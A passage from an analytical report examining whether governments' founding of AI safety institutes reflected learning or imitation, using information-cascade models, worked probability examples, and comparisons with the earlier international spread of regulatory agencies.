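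The big revisions in London and Washington had mostly political causes, but several smaller changes look more like learning. Singapore separated AI grades from human ones in the network's joint tests after other members asked it to. Canada mostly funded research for the first two years, then promised money for evaluating models in its 2026 strategy. In October 2026, the British government proposed powers to inspect AI companies, soon after its testers had lost early access to American models. If the lost access prompted that proposal, Britain was learning from its own experience. Most of the evidence of learning comes from governments that already had an institute and were deciding what to do with it.

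### How careful governments can copy without learning

A government can have good reasons to follow others and still add nothing to what anyone knows. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models how this happens. People decide in turn whether to adopt something. Each has a private judgement that is more often right than wrong, and sees what earlier people did but not what they thought. A cascade begins when the earlier choices outweigh any one person's judgement, and from then on everyone makes the same choice, whatever they privately believe.

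The consequences can be serious. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review of the research since then, mentions patients who refuse good kidneys for transplant because earlier patients in the queue refused them.

Suppose that Britain, the United States and Japan decide in that order whether to found an institute. At the outset, institutes are as likely to be worthwhile as not. Each government's private judgement is right 70% of the time, and a government whose evidence is evenly balanced follows its own judgement. Britain adopts, which reveals that its judgement was favourable. The United States then adopts too. If its own judgement had been unfavourable, the evidence would have balanced and it would have declined, so its choice also reveals a favourable judgement. For Japan, the odds that institutes are worthwhile are now

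(0.7 / 0.3)² = 5.4 to 1.

If Japan privately doubts it, the odds fall to 5.4 × (0.3 / 0.7) = 2.3 to 1. They still favour adoption, so Japan founds an institute against its own judgement. Canada learns nothing from Japan's decision, because Japan would have adopted either way. Canada therefore faces the same choice and makes the same decision, as does every government after it. A dozen institutes could then rest on the judgement of only two governments.

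The cascade can also be wrong. If institutes are not worthwhile, the chance that Britain and the United States both wrongly favour them is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The chance that both rightly decline is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If they disagree, their choices cancel out and the next two governments start afresh. The chance that the eventual cascade is mistaken is therefore

0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49) = about 16%.

This is better than the 30% error rate of a government deciding alone, but if eleven governments revealed their honest judgements and followed the majority, they would be wrong only about 8% of the time. The original model breaks ties by a coin toss, which raises the chance of a mistaken cascade to about 25%. Under that rule, a doubtful American government might have adopted because of the coin toss, so two adoptions would be weaker evidence.

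#### Whether Britain and America count as two

The calculation changes if the United States adopted only because Britain had. Japan should then count only one favourable judgement, which gives odds of 2.3 to 1. Its own doubt brings the odds back to even, and it declines. Governments may easily miss this dependence. *Naïve herding in rich-information settings* (Eyster and Rabin, 2010) models people who assume that everyone before them judged independently. They give the earliest movers too much weight, because they count them again in each follower's choice, and they can end up fully confident in a wrong decision.

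The British and American announcements of 2023 look much more like one judgement than two. They came within a week of each other, used the same name for the new institutes, and followed close work between the two governments on the summit. Washington may have made its plan before Sunak's October speech, but that wouldn't make the decisions independent.

Two governments can talk to each other without one copying the other. If these two had compared their evidence and both found it convincing, their joint decision would deserve as much weight as two separate ones. There is no public sign that they did, and neither had much evidence about testing institutes to compare. Biden's order shows that Washington had reached its own view that somebody should test frontier models, but the order contains much less about whether that required a new institute.

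An official in Tokyo could reasonably have been unsure how independent the Americans were. Suppose the official gave an even chance that Washington would have followed Britain regardless. If institutes are worthwhile, the chance of an American adoption is then 85%, and if they are not, it is 65%. The two adoptions together give odds of

(0.7 × 0.85) / (0.3 × 0.65) = about 3 to 1.

A doubtful Japan would be left with odds of 1.3 to 1, or about 57%. It would still adopt, because any chance that the Americans judged for themselves raises the odds above even. But it would have much less reason to be confident than if there had been two independent adoptions, which would have left it at 70%.

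A well-informed leader can make the problem worse. If Britain's judgement were right 80% of the time, a doubtful United States would still see odds of 1.7 to 1 that Britain was right, and would follow at once. Everyone would then rely on Britain alone and be wrong 20% of the time, compared with 16% if all the governments were equally well informed. Bikhchandani and colleagues prove that later deciders do better when the leader is slightly less well informed than they are than when it is slightly better informed. Britain had hired more specialists than other governments, so it was a natural leader.

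#### Where the model fits badly

Cascades break easily because they rest on little information. Bikhchandani and colleagues give the example of 84 maize growers in a New Mexico village. The share planting a new hybrid, which yielded three times as much, rose from nothing in 1945 to 60% in 1947. Two years later it had fallen to 3%, because the villagers had decided the hybrid tasted worse.

In May 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute cited reports that most leading developers had withheld models from British testers. Singapore designated its institute five days later, and South Korea and Canada opened theirs that November. If these countries had acted only out of trust in the British example, the news might have stopped at least one of them. Canada had already promised the money, but a cascade alone probably does not explain why Singapore and South Korea went ahead. Conformity is more likely to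 survive bad news when joining brings a benefit that grows with the number of members, and an international network offers that kind of benefit.

Governments also know more about one another than the people in the cascade model do. They can ask questions, and they can choose how much to spend as well as whether to adopt. Britain showed more conviction by committing money until the end of the decade than the United States did by committing $10 million for a year. The 1992 paper cites a result by Lee that people who can choose from a continuous range of actions generally converge on the right one. The cascade model is therefore most useful for the first months, when other governments could see that Britain and the United States had acted but knew little about why.

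### Summits, seats and advisers

The summits explain the timing of governments' decisions better than their choice of an institute. A minister speaking in Seoul or Paris could have announced a research fund or a new law instead. The summits did make an institute an attractive choice, because the hosts had already praised the idea and other delegations would recognise it. The Centre for Future Generations calls the resulting competition to shape AI governance healthy. It may have been, but a government can compete without knowing whether its institute will find anything.

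Some of the advice that governments received openly presented an institute as a way to take part in international discussions. In June 2024, Mohanty and Bharadwaj argued that an institute would keep India involved in the summit discussions, including the next one in France. They also thought it could help counteract burdensome regulation and make Indian AI easier to sell abroad. These are sensible aims, but an institute could achieve them without ever finding a dangerous flaw in an AI system.

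The United States and Japan set up their institutes before anyone had agreed to create the network, so the prospect of a seat in it cannot have motivated them. That prospect much better explains the decisions of Singapore and South Korea, and the safety role that the EU gave its AI Office. India, France and China also had reasons to want a recognisable body before the Paris summit, though China was not a member of the network.

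Advisers and staff also spread the model. Paul Christiano, for example, moved from the British advisory board to the American institute. Araujo and Guest, who helped write the fullest early description of the model, also advised on who should join the network. Researchers from Oxford helped draft a concept for a German institute. People like these can spread both a fashion for such institutes and practical knowledge. Christiano had seen British testing take shape, so he could have brought both to Washington.

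The advice was often about how to start an institute. The Centre for Future Generations wrote its comparison for civil servants planning new institutes. It identified talent, speed and flexibility as features of the "successful models so far", but acknowledged that outcomes were still difficult to assess. A government that followed this advice would have learned how Britain assembled a team quickly, but that is useful only if the team does worthwhile work.

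The movement of people best explains the similarities in testing, and the wish for a seat in the network best explains why governments with little access to models still adopted the name. Summit deadlines explain many of the dates but little else. None of the three causes fully replaces imitation as an explanation, because a government can imitate others to impress a summit audience or to match its peers in the network.

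### Earlier agencies that spread between countries

Governments have copied agencies from one another before, and scholars have had longer to study those cases. *International organizations as teachers of norms* (Finnemore 1993) traces the spread of national science policy bodies to UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, which taught governments that a modern state ought to direct its science. The usual explanation is that countries create new agencies to meet economic, military or political needs. In that case, the countries that founded science policy bodies should have been those with many scientists or large research budgets, but Finnemore found that countries' circumstances varied enormously at the time of adoption.

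Britain has played a similar part for AI institutes. It hosted the first summit, offered other countries help and presented the network as a group of bodies like its own. But need explains more here than it did in Finnemore's study. The United States, which has most of the leading developers, was the first to follow Britain. Nearly all the others have an AI industry or a research base of some size. Kenya most resembles the countries that puzzled Finnemore.

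Independent regulators of markets such as telecoms and electricity offer a larger comparison. *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Capitalism* (Gilardi, 2005) covers seven areas of regulation in 17 western European countries from about 1950 to 2002. It tests rival explanations together to estimate what made a government more likely, in any given year, to create an independent regulator in an area that had none.

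| What changed | Estimated yearly chance before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The government privatised a utility | 4% | 14% |
| An EU telecoms directive came into play | 3% | 42% |
| The share of similar regulators already in existence rose from 10% to 90% | 3% | 33% |

The two figures in each row can be compared only with each other, because the estimates depend on what the analysis held constant. Domestic need, outside pressure and the example of others all had large effects. Gilardi concludes that emulation supplemented, rather than replaced, the practical reasons for having a regulator. The evidence cannot establish learning, because the analysis counted every existing regulator equally, whether it had done well or badly. Something else that grew over the same years could also have contributed to the effect attributed to the example of others.

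The same mixture of causes is the most likely explanation for AI institutes, although there are far too few of them for a similar estimate. EU law could push member states towards independent telecoms regulators, but no outside body had comparable power to make Japan or Canada found an AI institute.

*The Global Diffusion of Regulatory Agencies* (Jordana, Levi-Faur and Fernández i Marín, 2011) widened the comparison to 48 countries and 15 sectors between 1966 and 2007. By Atanasov's summary, about 73% of the 720 combinations of country and sector had a regulatory agency by the end of 2007. Governments founded fewer than five agencies a year until the 1980s, and more than 15 a year from the 1990s until 2002.

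The study also looked at where each government found its example. A government might copy the same sector abroad, as when one country's telecoms regulator inspires another's, or a different sector at home, as when a country with an electricity regulator creates one for telecoms. The study also considered influential countries and sectors more generally. In a 2009 working-paper version, the researchers argued that different causes matter at different stages of the spread, so a single explanation for early and late adopters is likely to mislead.

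Domestic examples were also important for AI institutes. Britain looked to its vaccine taskforce, the Americans to NIST's consortia, Canada to CIFAR and German scholars to SPRIND. Much of the working design came from these examples, so studying only what each country took from London would miss it.

The regulators were also very durable. Many merged, changed their names or were reorganised, but Jordana and colleagues found almost no complete closures. The British and American institutes have likewise survived changes of name and government. The institutes' survival is weak evidence that they are useful, since agencies tend to survive anyway.

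### A judgement for each adopter

The table gives the most likely main explanation for each choice. "Domestic" means an independent response, in which a government built on its own institutions or responded to its own needs. "Imitation" includes adopting a name or role to gain standing among other governments.

| Adopter | Mandate | Testing | Staffing |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Domestic programme in a British form | Joint development, then learning; domestic again in 2026 | Domestic, with some shared specialists |
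| Japan | Imitation, with a domestic purpose from the G7 | Learning from American guidance and joint tests | Domestic |
| Canada | Imitation | Mostly domestic research | Domestic |
| Singapore | Imitation, added to existing work | Domestic, then learning | Domestic |
| South Korea | Imitation, later placed in a domestic law | Learning through joint tests | Domestic |
| European Union | Domestic, with a safety role added by imitation | Domestic powers, then learning | Domestic |
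| France | Domestic work with a new label | Domestic, then learning | Domestic |
| India | Imitation of the label, domestic content | Too little evidence | Domestic |
| China | Imitation, for a foreign audience | Domestic | Domestic |
| Australia | Mixed | Learning through joint tests | Too little evidence |
| Germany | Some learning from one case, and imitation | Too early to judge | Domestic so far |

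Imitation is most persuasive as an explanation of the institutes' mandates, especially in Canada and Singapore. Canada's launch documents did not compare an institute with any alternative, and Singapore mainly renamed an existing centre. Japan had a better reason of its own, the Hiroshima Process, but it still adopted the British name and form.

Germany has the best claim to have learned before deciding on a mandate, but only from one case, Mythos. The judgements for South Korea and Australia are the least certain, because both governments had several plausible motives and left little public evidence of which motive came first.

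The evidence of learning is strongest in testing, because joint exercises let engineers compare their scores and gave newer institutes practice. But the exercises did not teach them how valuable testing before release is. American officials wanted testing again in 2026 because of Mythos, not because of anything they had learned from other countries.

Most governments staffed their institutes with people they already had, under existing employment rules. This was partly a sensible way to save money, but it left several institutes without a large team of their own. If governments had been studying what made the British institute effective, its unusual freedom to hire would have been an obvious thing to examine. Participants in the German debate did examine it, almost three years after the British taskforce began recruiting, and the German government has not yet acted on their advice.

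### How much confidence several institutes deserve

These judgements affect how far the number of institutes counts as evidence that the model works. Agreement among eleven adopters would count for a lot if each had weighed the evidence separately, but most were watching Britain and one another, so it counts for much less. The decisions do show that many governments wanted some technical expertise in AI.

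When several institutes test the same AI model and find nothing alarming, their origin matters less than how much their tests have in common. Suppose each of three institutes has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous capability. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it 0.3³ = 2.7% of the time. But suppose 20 of those 30 percentage points come from one shared cause, such as a developer giving every institute an early version without the capability. Then all three miss it about 20% of the time, and adding a fourth institute would hardly lower that figure.

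British and American testers had a mild form of this problem in 2024, when both received an early version of o1 that made errors with its tools. Two institutes with no shared history would have had the same trouble with that version. The institutes also depend on the same few developers, most of them American, so a single request from Washington can delay several foreign tests at once.

Institutes add to the problem when they copy one another's methods. If those in the network's pilot had all used the same program, they might have missed the faulty mathematics score. An institute that works differently from Britain's can therefore contribute more than a closer copy would. Singapore's reviewers, for example, found weak safeguards in other languages, which an English test would have missed. Institutes also benefit when they don't have to rely on the version of a model that a developer chooses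 to send. The EU can legally demand access to a model on its market, and any institute can download an open one.
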